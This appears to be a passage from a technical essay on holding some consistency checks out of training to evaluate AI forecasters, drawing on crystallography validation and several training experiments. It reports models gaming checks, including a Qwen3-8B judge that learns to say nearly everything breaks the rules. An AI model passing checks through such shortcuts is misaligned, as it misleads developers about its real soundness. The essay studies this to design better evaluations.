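Conditional probability and its chained version are the two relation types that correlate most strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, but they are also among the most closely related. The chained version applies the conditional rule to P and Q, then to "P and Q" and R. Someone who looked only at the correlations might train on one and reserve the other for evaluation without noticing this overlap.

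The forecaster that Yuan and colleagues trained has a similar problem. Negation and its extension to several exclusive outcomes, both training relations, together imply additivity where the outcomes cover every possibility. The chances of A, B and "neither" sum to one, and so do the chances of "A or B" and "neither". The chance of "A or B" must therefore equal the sum of the chances of A and B. Only three of the ten types in the table, those that involve conditional questions, would be logically new to that forecaster.

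A relation implied by the training relations can still be useful for evaluation. An expected-evidence instance contains the questions P, Q, "P given Q" and "P given not Q", but not "P and Q". If a model trained on the four simpler relations fails it, the model must violate at least one of them for these events, so the training has not generalized to them. Passing is less informative, because it may only mean that the training relations hold on new questions.

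One relation often implies another but not the reverse, so it matters which one is reserved for evaluation. Expected evidence doesn't imply conditional probability, since answering 50% to every question satisfies the first and violates the second. Training on expected evidence and reserving conditional probability therefore leaves a model more ways to fail the evaluation than the opposite split.

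An implied relation is also guaranteed to hold exactly only if the training relations do. The derivation uses five equalities, because it applies conditional probability twice. If each is off by up to 0.02, expected evidence can be off by up to 0.10. A model can therefore come close to satisfying every training relation and still fail an implied one by a wide margin.

### A relation that the others leave open

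Let P be "Congress passes the bill" and Q be "the president signs it". A forecaster answers

F(P) = 0.5, F(Q given P) = 0.9, F(P and Q) = 0.1.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a bill passing (P), 0.9 to the president signing it (Q) if it passes, and 0.1 to the bill being both passed and signed. The forecaster satisfies negation if it also gives 0.5 to the bill not passing, 0.1 to the president not signing a bill that has passed, and 0.9 to the bill not being both passed and signed. It satisfies paraphrase if it gives the same answers to any rewording. But it violates conditional probability, which requires F(P and Q) to be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, not 0.1. The violation is about 0.18 by the arbitrage measure, roughly eighteen times the failure threshold.

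More training relations of the same kind wouldn't help. The president can sign only a bill that has passed, so if the forecaster sets F(Q) to 0.1 and F(P or Q) to 0.5, its unconditional answers are coherent and satisfy all seven relation types that don't use conditional questions. These answers imply that the president would sign a passed bill with probability 0.2, but none of the seven types connects this number to the 0.9 that the forecaster gives when asked directly. Conditional probability is therefore a logically separate family from those seven types.

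### What a model learns need not follow the logic

Logic shows what would follow if a model satisfied its training relations on every question, but real models fall short of that, sometimes even on the training relation itself. Paleka and colleagues give an example from their run-time correction system, which asks a reworded version of each question and adjusts the two answers to make them consistent. Suppose the underlying model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system uses the first two answers to correct the first to about 0.55, and the last two to correct the second to about 0.65. The corrected answers are still 0.10 apart, just as before, even though the system applied the paraphrase rule correctly each time.

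Trained models can have similar gaps. *Position* lists incomplete logical generalization among the failures that persist in the largest language models, and gives the example of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A". This example is only suggestive here because it concerns facts rather than rules about probabilities. But a model that has learned conditional probability and negation may likewise fail to combine them, in which case an implied relation can be a demanding test.

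A model can also pass a relation that its training relations don't imply. For example, a forecaster could satisfy negation and paraphrase but violate expected evidence by giving P a probability of 0.5 overall and 0.9 whether or not Q happens. But if training on negation and paraphrase teaches a model to answer 50% to everything, it will also pass expected evidence, consequence, "and-or", "and" and "or". A pass on any of these five relations could therefore come from that shortcut, even though the training relations imply none of them.

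A proof of independence therefore can't show that training on other relations will leave a reserved relation unaffected. To find out, a developer has to train a model on the proposed training relations and test it on the reserved one. When Paleka and colleagues optimized on one relation type, the others did not reliably improve, but the researchers tried only a few combinations and used run-time correction instead of training.

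### How crystallographers used up a reserved relation

Protein crystallographers have used reserved tests for more than thirty years, and one of their tests has lost much of its value because refinement programs began to optimize it. To find a protein's structure, they send X-rays through a crystal, record the strengths of the scattered beams, called reflections, and build a model of where each atom is. A refinement program then adjusts the model until the reflections it predicts match the recorded ones. The traditional measure of fit, the R value, is the total difference between the predicted and observed amplitudes divided by the total observed amplitude. Because the program adjusts the model to improve this fit, an incorrect model can have a fairly good R value.

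Richardson, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Model validation*, date efforts to validate structures to around 1990, after researchers traced the protein chain wrongly in two prominent cases. Brünger (1992), in *Free R value*, proposed leaving a test set of reflections out of modeling and refinement and computing the R value on those reflections alone. In his examples, this free R value correlated highly with the accuracy of the model's phases, a part of the diffraction information that experiments usually provide poorly or not at all.

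The free R value is calculated from reserved instances of the same measurement, the smallest degree of separation in the table, and it works only if those instances are independent of the rest. *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions* (2015) explains that this fails in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules with electrons, because the data points can be so strongly correlated that a random test set isn't independent. Even in crystallography, a researcher may have used the test set by mistake. *PDB_REDO* (2012) describes software that re-refines published structures and checks for signs of this, such as a free R value that is lower than the ordinary one or suspiciously close to it. A developer could apply the same test to consistency checks, by investigating whether a supposedly reserved relation was really kept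 out of training if the model violates it as rarely as the training relations.

The Ramachandran plot is more like a reserved relation type. A protein's backbone can rotate about two bonds in each amino acid, and the plot shows the pair of angles for every amino acid in the model. Most pairs strain the molecule. Richardson and colleagues report that the outlier region covers 60% of the plot for most amino acids, but only one in 5,000 examples from well-determined structures falls there. Having many outliers is therefore a sign that a model is bad, even if it fits the data. The plot became a common test after the validation program PROCHECK introduced it in 1993.

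Refinement programs could also optimize the angles. *A Global Ramachandran Score Identifies Protein Structures with Unlikely Stereochemistry* (Sobolev, Afonine and colleagues, 2020) traces this option back to X-PLOR, a program from 1993, so the plot was never strictly reserved for validation. The option is most useful for low-resolution data, which don't contain enough information to place the backbone. *Use of knowledge-based restraints in phenix.refine to improve macromolecular refinement* (2012) describes adding two versions of it to a widely used program. Both significantly improved the Ramachandran statistics in a test on 19 low-resolution models. One version pushes each outlier to the nearest allowed point.

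This corrects small errors in an amino acid's position but can hide large ones. Sobolev and colleagues note that more than half of all atomic models contain backbone segments fitted the wrong way round. The correct angles for such a segment are far away on the plot, so moving it to the nearest allowed point removes the warning without fixing the error. One cryo-EM model, refined with Ramachandran restraints, had 97.6% of its amino acids in the most favorable regions and 0.4% outliers. The higher-resolution model it was based on had 93.3% and 1.6%, so anyone who counted outliers would have preferred the lower-resolution model.

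Sobolev and colleagues recommended another score, Rama-Z, which compares the overall distribution of the angles with that in high-quality structures. Three researchers had proposed it in 1997, but it had never become a standard test. The reference structures have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Sobolev and colleagues consider a score above 3 or below −3 improbable. The blurrier cryo-EM model scored 2.5, which they call suspicious, because its angles lay in an unnatural grid. The model it came from scored a normal −1.6. Another structure, which scored an improbable −4.7, had amino acids lined up along the borders of the allowed regions, probably because strong restraints had pushed many outliers just inside.

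Rama-Z uses the same angles as the Ramachandran plot, so it is a new statistic on the same relation. It helps because refinement had usually targeted individual amino acids and not the overall distribution. A program that also optimized the distribution could presumably satisfy Rama-Z too. Developers could similarly plot a histogram of violations, which would show whether a model trained to stay under the failure threshold of 0.01 has many instances just below it. The failure rate alone wouldn't show this.

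Afonine, Sobolev and colleagues (2023), in *Overall protein structure quality assessment using hydrogen-bonding parameters*, looked for a measure further from what refinement optimizes, and chose the lengths and angles of hydrogen bonds. They also deliberately identified helices and sheets with a method that, unlike a popular one, doesn't rely on hydrogen bonds. To test the measure, they displaced the atoms of an accurate model by about 0.7 ångströms and refined it again with artificially blurred data. Ordinary restraints left the hydrogen bonds distorted. Adding restraints on the Ramachandran angles and on helices and sheets made the hydrogen bonds substantially more realistic, although not as good as in the original model.

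However, the restraints on helices and sheets hold their hydrogen bonds near a standard length, so the program had partly targeted the new measure directly. The improvement therefore doesn't show that optimizing one measure helps a separate one. A developer who reserves a relation for evaluation should likewise check what each training objective constrains, because the overlap may not be clear from the objective's name.

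Crystallographers also disagree about whether to reserve the Ramachandran plot for validation. Williams (2019), in *CaBLAM fixing and interpretation in comprehensive validation for cryo-EM*, a mailing-list discussion, warned that restraining the angles makes it very easy to produce a model that looks better than it is, though he allowed that careful use could help. Another participant considered such restraints absolutely necessary at low resolution. Both may be right, because when the data are too poor to determine a structure, researchers need everything they know about proteins to build it and have little left to test it with. Sobolev (2026), in *Validation*, a set of training slides, advises against using restraints to remove outliers from a poor starting model, and presents Rama-Z and hydrogen bonds as further tests.

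### Dividing a set of relations

A developer can begin by working out which relations the proposed training relations imply. They can show that a relation follows with a derivation, like the one for expected evidence, or that it doesn't with a single counterexample, like the set of answers about the bill. Negation, "but" and consequence are linear conditions, so standard optimization software can search for the answers that most violate a candidate relation while satisfying all the training relations. Conditional probability multiplies answers together, which makes the search harder and a failure to find a counterexample less conclusive.

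The next step is to list simple strategies, such as always answering 50%, and compute which relation types each one satisfies. Relation types belong in the same family if one implies another or if the same simple strategy satisfies them. Grouping them by the form of their equations is less reliable. *Position* distinguishes invariances, where a change to the input should not change the output, from equivariances, where the output should change in a corresponding way. Paraphrase is an invariance and negation is an equivariance, so this grouping would separate them even though always answering 50% satisfies both.

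Of the ten types in the table, a developer could train on the seven without conditional questions and reserve conditional probability and its chained version for evaluation. The remaining type, expected evidence, follows partly from conditional probability, so training on it would expose the reserved family. It is also a weak evaluation relation, because a forecaster that always answers 50% passes it. The developer could leave it out of training and give it little weight in evaluation. The two reserved relations should count as one result, because a forecaster that satisfies conditional probability throughout will automatically pass the chained version.

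*Position* also describes a kind of relation that the ten types don't include, between a model's behavior and its own description of that behavior. A developer could ask a forecaster how its forecast would change if rates rose, then tell it in a separate conversation that rates have risen and compare the new forecast with its prediction. The developer could also reserve this family of relations for evaluation, provided they have not trained the model to predict its own answers.

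Reserving a whole family of relations for evaluation prevents a model from training on it, and the loss is greatest for the most informative relations. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster will struggle to satisfy many different checks without a consistent model of the world. If so, the relations that are hardest to satisfy by a shortcut are also the most likely to teach a model something. They suggest drawing checks at random from many types during training, which would help the model learn but would leave no family in reserve.

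The earlier example, in which 10% of models are sound, can be extended to show what is at stake. Suppose a strong check passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones, while a weak check passes 90% and 45%. Training on either check repairs 30% of the unsound models that fail it and disguises the rest. If the two checks are independent and there is no spillover, the results are:

| Training check | Reserved check | Sound models among those that pass the reserved check |
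|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 75% |
| Strong | Weak | 51% |

Training on the strong check leaves more models sound, 34% compared with 25%, but the developer is worse at recognizing which ones are sound. To match the 75%, training would have to repair about 61% of the unsound models that fail, twice the assumed share.

This advantage depends on keeping the strong check separate. Suppose training on the weak check also teaches half of the unsound models that would have failed the strong check to pass it. Then only 35% of the models that pass the strong check are sound, and the developer would do better to reserve the weak check, if it comes from a family that training doesn't affect.

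The drawbacks of holding data back also affect whether people reserve any at all. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* (2014) reports that crystallographers' test sets had shrunk from 10% or more of the data to 5% or less. By 2015, cryo-EM researchers had several ways to hold data back but seldom used them, presumably because leaving out more of the signal gave worse structures.

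A developer who needs to include conditional probability in the final model's training could first train several smaller models, each without one family of relations, and test each on the family left out of its training. If the model trained without conditional questions still answers them coherently and forecasts well on resolved questions, that supports the training method. This would be indirect evidence about the final model, but that model's own passes would add little because it is trained on all the families.

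## Measuring transfer to untrained relations in forecasting models

A developer who trains several small forecasters, each on a different relation type, can arrange the results in a matrix with a row for each training relation and a column for each relation on which the developer measures violations. The entries where row and column differ measure transfer, which is the change in violations on a relation that the model never trained on. Three experiments fill in parts of such a matrix. One corrected forecasts at run time, one trained a model only for accuracy, and one trained a model for both accuracy and consistency.

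### Building the matrix

The developer first writes check instances for every relation type, using base questions that won't appear in training. The procedure is then:

1. Measure the model's average violation Vⱼ on each relation type j.
2. Train a copy of the model on one relation type, i.
3. Measure the violations again on the same instances, and obtain the probabilities in the same way. Call the result Vᵢⱼ.
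4. Record the relative change, Tᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ / Vⱼ − 1.
5. Start again from the original model with the next training relation.

An entry of −0.40 means that violations fell by 40%. But training on negation also gives the model more practice at forecasting, and that alone could reduce violations. The developer therefore needs a control, another copy of the model trained the same way on the same questions but without any reward for consistency. If Cⱼ is the control's violation on relation j, the change due to the consistency training is Vᵢⱼ / Cⱼ − 1.

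The control can make a large difference, because anything that makes answers less noisy will also make them more consistent. Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster each question ten times and averaged the answers. This reduced the squared error on negation pairs by 76%, without any training or use of relations between questions.

Training runs also differ by chance. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model without a consistency penalty, the negation error fell by 38%, 61% and 58% across three random seeds. A developer who does only one run per row could mistake a gap this large for a difference between training relations. Check instances built from the same base question aren't independent, so a developer has to treat them as one group when calculating a margin of error. Yuan and colleagues did this by resampling whole groups of related questions 10,000 times.

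Finally, the matrix needs a column for accuracy, such as the Brier score on questions that have since resolved. Without it, the developer can't tell whether more consistent answers are also more accurate.

### Four patterns and what they would mean

The matrix below uses invented numbers to show changes relative to the control. A negative number is an improvement in every column, including the Brier score.

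| Training relation | Negation | Paraphrase | Consequence | Conditional probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | −30% | −25% | −35% | −70% | −8% |
| Negation | −85% | −50% | −40% | −30% | +3% |
| Paraphrase | −2% | −75% | +1% | −3% | −6% |
| Consequence | +2% | 0% | −90% | +1% | 0% |

Training on conditional probability reduced violations on all the other relations and made the forecasts more accurate. The simplest explanation is that the model got better at estimating probabilities, and its answers agree more because more of them are nearly right. If so, this training would help more models pass the checks on reserved relations by making their forecasts more accurate.

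Training on negation also made the model more consistent on relations it hadn't trained on, but its forecasts became slightly less accurate. This is spillover, because the model passes the reserved checks more easily without its forecasts becoming any sounder. This row has the largest average reduction in violations in the matrix, so a developer who left out the accuracy column would probably report it as the greatest success.

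In the paraphrase row, accuracy improved but consistency on the reserved relations didn't. Perhaps the model now gives steadier answers but still handles each kind of question separately. If so, consistency on the reserved relations would understate how much the model improved.

Training on the consequence relation taught the model to satisfy only that relation. The training was of little use, but the relations reserved for evaluation are as informative as before.

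These readings are possible explanations that need testing, because each row contains only averages, and a check's diagnostic value depends on how often sound and unsound models pass it. A developer with many seeds or several starting models can also compare models within a row. If models with fewer violations of a reserved relation were more accurate before training but not after, the relation has lost diagnostic value, regardless of how its average changed.

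### Correcting forecasts at run time

Paleka and colleagues came closest to a real matrix with their run-time correction system, ArbitrageForecaster. It uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and leaves the model's weights alone. To correct a forecast of P on negation, the system takes four steps:

1. It asks GPT-4o-mini for the probability of P.
2. A language model writes the negation of P, and the system asks GPT-4o-mini for the probability of that.
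3. The system computes the new prices that would guarantee a trader the largest profit against these two probabilities. The new prices are always consistent with each other.
4. It returns the new price of P as its forecast.

For paraphrase, step 3 amounts to averaging the two answers in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For negation, it averages the answer for P with one minus the answer for "not P", again in log-odds.

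The answers to P and "not P" can still be inconsistent after this correction, because the system corrects each with a separately written question. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure up to depth 4. At depth 2, the system follows the same steps but puts its questions to the depth-1 forecaster instead of GPT-4o-mini, and each further depth uses the forecaster from the depth before. With paraphrase, a depth-4 forecast is a weighted average over five wordings, each a rewording of the last, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. They proved that if the repeated corrections settle on probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the violations shrink to zero. The proof requires the system to rewrite a question the same way every time, which is possible for negation and paraphrase but not for relation types that bring in a second event.

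Expected evidence is one of those types. Nesting it would produce questions of the form "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory. Paleka and colleagues instead applied the expected-evidence correction up to four times in a row, each time with a new event Q. They also tried a combined system that corrected first on negation and then on paraphrase.

The table shows the relative change in the average arbitrage violation after four rounds, calculated from Paleka and colleagues' results on questions generated from news articles. They describe the results on their other question sets as very similar.

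| Measured on | Before | Corrected on negation | Corrected on paraphrase | Corrected on both | Corrected on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | −89% | −33% | −92% | −31% |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | −62% | −85% | −92% | −62% |
| Consequence | 0.005 | −80% | −80% | −80% | −60% |
| And-or | 0.017 | +106% | −24% | −6% | −35% |
| And | 0.006 | +483% | −33% | +100% | −83% |
| Or | 0.007 | −86% | −57% | −86% | −57% |
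| But | 0.053 | +102% | −9% | +57% | −34% |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | +111% | +15% | +24% | −35% |
| Chained conditional | 0.084 | +62% | −6% | +37% | −48% |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | −53% | −20% | −67% | −53% |
| All ten together | 0.030 | +53% | −13% | +3% | −43% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | +9% | −5% | +9% | −6% |

Each correction reduced failures on the relation it targeted. Negation failures fell from 43% to 9% of instances, and paraphrase failures fell from 27% to 3%. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency on the relations they hadn't corrected for.

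The negation results are the clearest evidence for that conclusion. Only four of the nine other relation types improved (paraphrase, consequence, "or" and expected evidence), while five got worse and the Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.201.

Instances of all five worsened types contain an "and" question, such as "Will P and Q both happen?", while none of the types that improved needs one. This may be because GPT-4o-mini misjudges the negations of these questions. Suppose it gives 0.6 to each of two events, 0.4 to both happening and 0.8 to at least one happening, which is coherent. It should then give 0.6 to the events not both happening, but if it treats "not both" as "neither", it gives 0.2. The correction averages 0.4 with 0.8 (1 − 0.2) in log-odds and returns 0.62 for both events happening, which is more than the 0.6 for either event alone. This one mistake violates the "and", "and-or"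 and conditional probability checks.

The averages can't confirm this explanation, but Yuan and colleagues found a related weakness in a much newer system. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, even though each question and its negation concern the same event. Averaging a forecast with a worse one can easily make it worse. A general drift toward 50% would explain less of the pattern, because results on the "and" and "and-or" checks also got worse, and answering 50% to every question satisfies both.

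A developer's conclusion from this experiment would have depended on which relation was reserved. With paraphrase, consequence, "or" or expected evidence in reserve, the developer would have seen violations fall by 53 to 86% and inferred that the correction generalizes. With conditional probability in reserve, the developer would have seen violations more than double, correctly signaling the loss of accuracy. Violations of conditional probability don't always track accuracy, though. Under the paraphrase correction they rose by 15% while the Brier score improved by 5%. The average over all ten types moved in the same direction as the Brier score in all four columns, as did "and", "but" and the chained conditional. However, four variants of one model are too few to establish a rule.

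The expected-evidence column looks like the invented row for conditional probability, with lower average violations on all ten types and a better Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had predicted such a result because the correction adjusts a forecast of P in light of another event Q, much as a careful forecaster would. They still concluded that the evidence for the prediction was unclear. One reason for caution is that the average violation can fall while the failure rate rises. For negation, the average fell by 31%, but the share of instances that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so large violations shrank while more small ones crossed the threshold.

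There was also no control. Each correction uses several answers instead of one, and averaging alone can reduce noise and violations. Averaging may fully explain the results in the paraphrase column. For expected evidence, Paleka and colleagues propose comparing the system with a forecaster that simply considers the same related questions in its written reasoning before it answers.

Relative changes also overstate the effect when the starting value is small. The 483% increase for "and" is an absolute rise of 0.029, less than half the 0.069 rise for conditional probability, which is an increase of only 111%.

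The experiment covered so few relations because of cost. Correcting on all ten types takes 49 language model calls per question, and that number multiplies with each level of depth. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost at about $0.02 per question at depth 1 and about $2,500 at depth 4.

Run-time correction also differs from training in what it can transfer. The correction did not change GPT-4o-mini itself, so any change on other relations came from combining the model's existing answers. Training changes how a model arrives at its answers, and could transfer either more or less. Paleka and colleagues suggest connecting the two by training a model on the corrected forecasts and then repeating the correction with the trained model.

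### Training for accuracy alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did change a model's weights, but without rewarding consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles published up to April 2025. Most of the questions ask for the name of a person or place. The result is OpenForecaster-8B. For each question, the model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. The reward is

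R = 1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right, and R = −q² if it is wrong.

The leading 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The accuracy term matters most on hard questions. If a guess has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q = p, the Brier part gives an average reward of p², which is only 0.0025 for a guess with a 5% chance. A model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the accuracy term reduced that to about 4%.

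The training data also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with the ordinary Brier score as the reward. A separate penalty applied to answers in the wrong format. The reward never compared answers to different questions, and Chandak and colleagues made their design decisions using accuracy and Brier score on validation questions. All ten relation types were therefore evaluation relations for this model.

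Before and after training, they tested the model on the check instances that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions about events up to 2028. The table gives the average violation before training and its relative change after training, for both violation measures.

| Relation type | Arbitrage measure, before | Change | Frequentist measure, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | +46% | 0.198 | +37% |
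| Paraphrase | 0.030 | −33% | 0.157 | −17% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | −67% | 0.048 | −39% |
| And-or | 0.033 | −25% | 0.205 | −9% |
| And | 0.016 | −75% | 0.063 | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | −12% | 0.094 | +28% |
| But | 0.040 | −31% | 0.234 | −14% |
| Conditional probability | 0.039 | −15% | 0.227 | −2% |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 | −3% | 0.256 | +1% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | −18% | 0.240 | −19% |
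| All ten together | 0.031 | −15% | 0.172 | −4% |

The paper's main text reports larger overall improvements, of 44% and 19%, but averaging the violations across the ten relation types gives the 15% and 4% in the table. *OpenForecaster*, a blog post about the model, also reports the smaller figures.

Training for accuracy made the model more consistent on most relation types, even though the training did not reward consistency. The model's forecasts also improved. On 302 open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. But consistency improved little on the two relation types where it best tracks accuracy across models. Consistency on conditional probability improved by 15% on one measure and 2% on the other, and consistency on its chained version hardly changed.

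Consistency on negation got considerably worse on both measures. A developer who judged the model by negation alone would have preferred the less accurate version. Knowing whether the probabilities of an event and its negation summed to more or less than 1 would help explain why. Most of the training questions had many possible answers, so even a good guess was often wrong, and the model may have learned to give low probabilities in general, which would make the two sum to less than 1.

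Greater confidence could have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues tested a simple formula that pushes every forecast away from 50%, and it increased the squared negation error by 61% without adding any information. If a model gives 0.6 to both a question and its negation, the formula changes each forecast to 0.67, so their sum exceeds 1 by 0.34 instead of 0.20. A transfer matrix should therefore come with each model's average forecast and average distance from 50%.

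Accurate models can contradict themselves outside forecasting, too. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 logic questions, each with several reformulations. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but was consistent across all reformulations for only 60.3% of them. Logical changes such as negation caused most of the inconsistency. Consistency was 26.3 percentage points lower on the hardest of these changes than when the researchers put a sentence into the passive voice. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, its consistency rose to 85.4%.

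The OpenForecaster results compare a single trained model with its starting point, without a control to separate the effect of accuracy training from that of further training in general. The accuracy tests also used different questions from the consistency test. They covered events from 2025 and supplied the model with news articles, whereas the consistency test covered events up to 2028 without articles. The results therefore support the claim that accuracy training can transfer to consistency on most relations more strongly than they support any specific percentage.

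### Training and testing on the same relations

Yuan and colleagues rewarded accuracy and consistency together. Their reductions of 82 to 90% are all for relations used in training, so they fill only one three-column row of the matrix.

The experiment is still informative about transfer because Yuan and colleagues also trained versions with one component missing. The table compares these with the full method and with three methods that use no training. All figures are changes from the original GPT-5.1 forecasts.

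| Method | Brier score | Negation | Several exclusive outcomes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −88.9% | −90.2% | −82.5% |
| Training without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52.4% | −66.6% | −37.4% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's written reasoning | −2.7% | −85.0% | −86.8% | −79.4% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76.2% | −21.2% | −53.5% |
| Moving answers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
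| Instructing GPT-5.1 to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

The protocol calls for a control trained without the consistency penalty. Compared with this control, the full method reduced violations by a further 71 to 77%, depending on the relation type, but did not improve accuracy. The control's Brier score was slightly better, though the difference was well within chance (p = 0.70). The penalty therefore made the answers more consistent, and the accuracy gain came from the rest of the training.

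This comparison is imperfect. When Yuan and colleagues removed the consistency penalty, they gave its weight to the Brier score, raising that score's share of the objective from one-third to two-thirds. The control was therefore trained more strongly for accuracy, so the comparison could have missed a small accuracy gain from the penalty.

The control also avoids a problem with the headline figures. GPT-5.1 wrote its probabilities as numbers, whereas the fine-tuned model's forecasts are the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word, relative to "no". Switching between these methods can change violations even without training. The full method and the control both use next-word probabilities, so this effect does not contribute to the 71 to 77%.

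Removing the written reasoning had the opposite effect. The model stayed almost as consistent but kept less than a third of the accuracy gain. The reasoning contains the evidence GPT-5.1 found in its web searches. Without it, the model could still detect that two forecasts disagreed but had little basis for deciding which one to change. On negation, this version differed significantly from the full method in Brier score (p = 0.0002) but not in violations (p = 0.06).

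The last two methods in the table both remove every violation, but one improves accuracy and the other reduces it. Testing more instances of these relation types would be unlikely to reveal this difference.

The theorem shows that moving answers to the nearest consistent set always lowers the total squared error across the whole group of related questions, but the forecast for an original question can still get worse. Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier score on the original questions only, which may explain why the gain seems small.

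The consistency penalty gives decision makers forecasts that contradict each other much less, even on new questions, with no measurable loss of accuracy. These results don't show whether the penalty also affects relations outside the training set. The fine-tuned model also receives all the related questions and their initial forecasts in a single prompt, so it can satisfy negation by comparing two numbers. This is easier than giving consistent answers to questions that arrive separately.

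### Filling in the missing entries

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues could yield a transfer result without any new training, because they already have three models trained with the consistency penalty and three trained without it. A tester could write conditional-probability instances for both groups, asking for the probabilities of P, "Q given P" and "P and Q", and compare their violations and Brier scores. If the models trained with the penalty have fewer violations but are no more accurate, the penalty has made a reserved relation easier to pass. If the violations are the same, conditional probability is still a usable evaluation relation for this kind of training.

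The tester would have to run the comparison twice, once with the three questions in one prompt and once with each asked separately. The first run tests whether the model can apply a new rule to numbers it can see, and the second tests whether its answers come from one view of the world. The accuracy of the forecast for "Q given P" is harder to measure, because that question only resolves if P happens.

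Leaving out one of the three training relations would reveal less, because they are so closely related that a model could pass a check on any one of them by learning the other two.

A full matrix requires much more computation. Ten training relations and a control, with three seeds each, make 33 training runs. Chandak and colleagues estimate that their final reinforcement learning run took about 1,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, so 33 such runs would take about 33,000 hours. Their whole project took roughly 20,000. Fine-tuning the same model on written examples took them about 40 hours, so 33 runs would take about 1,300. A developer could also use one row for each family of relations, which would require nine runs for two families and a control with three seeds each.

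Other training methods would need different rows. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a continuous penalty, derived from a theorem about rational preferences, to replace checks that each cover a subset of coherence properties. A broader penalty leaves fewer relations untrained, so the developer has to rely more on the accuracy column. Dragonevskiy sorts the traders who bet against a model into graded classes and predicts how training against them will generalize. A developer could test that prediction with one row per class.

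The columns could also include a measure of overall coherence, such as the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate for a whole set of events. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, that profit is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the forecasts, so the measure covers every relation among those events, including ones nobody thought to test. But it also counts violations of the training relation, so after training on negation, the profit could fall only because the model now satisfies negation. The separate columns would therefore still be needed.

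## Transfer in other kinds of consistency training

The forecasting experiments leave most of the transfer matrix empty. Outside forecasting, researchers have trained language models to be consistent when they recall facts, answer exam questions, apply rules and describe their own behavior. Some tested the trained model only on new instances of the relation used in training. Others used new formats, new relation types or separate measures of soundness, which indicate how far the training's effects reach.

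### New instances of the same relation

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe its own behavior correctly. The model first learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, between 0.1 and 0.9. When asked, it can write a sequence of flips for a coin or state the coin's probability of heads. The relation type requires the stated probability to match how often the model's own flips come up heads. The model had learned 50 of the coins from both flips and correct probabilities, but it had learned the other 50 only from flips and couldn't say how they were biased.

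The consistency training used 40 of the second group and left out 10. If the model's flips contained h heads and t tails and it stated a probability p, the reward was

h log p + t log(1 − p).

The total reward is highest when the stated probability p equals h/(h + t), so the model does best by reporting how often it actually produces heads. For 7 heads and 3 tails, the reward is −6.1 for stating 0.7 and −6.9 for stating 0.5. Pres and colleagues applied the reward only to the statements. If they had also applied it to the flips, the model could have become consistent by always producing heads and stating a probability of 1.

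They measured the result with R², which is 1 when the stated probabilities match the flips exactly and 0 or less when they do no better than a single average for every coin. R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on the 10 reserved coins, almost the same as the 0.65 on the 40 training coins. A comparison model that had learned the correct probabilities of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. Ten coins give only a rough estimate, but the model had clearly done more than memorize separate answers for the 40 training coins.

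Testing on new instances revealed less about a set of judge models, which are language models that decide whether another system's response breaks a rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave them 57 rules based on OpenAI's published guidelines for its models in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. A judge that finds a violation when asked about one rule alone should also find one when asked about all 57 together. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, decided that a response recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke the rule against regulated advice, then found no violation when it saw the full set. Six judges contradicted themselves in roughly 40 to 80% of 500 scenarios, almost always because they were more lenient when they saw the rules together.

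Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, when its verdict on the full set of rules agreed with the original model's separate answers on individual rules. On 500 new scenarios from the same sources, with the same 57 rules, its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. It changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of its judgments on individual rules. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens. The model now seems to go through the rules more carefully.

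The same training made Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, far more consistent, but afterwards it almost always answered that the response broke the rules. When a judge is asked about each of the 57 rules separately, it usually answers yes for at least one, so it can presumably do well on the combined question by saying yes without reading the response. Testing on new scenarios won't reveal this if always saying yes works equally well there. A developer could instead test the judge on random pairs of rules, where both separate answers should more often be no and always saying yes would fail.

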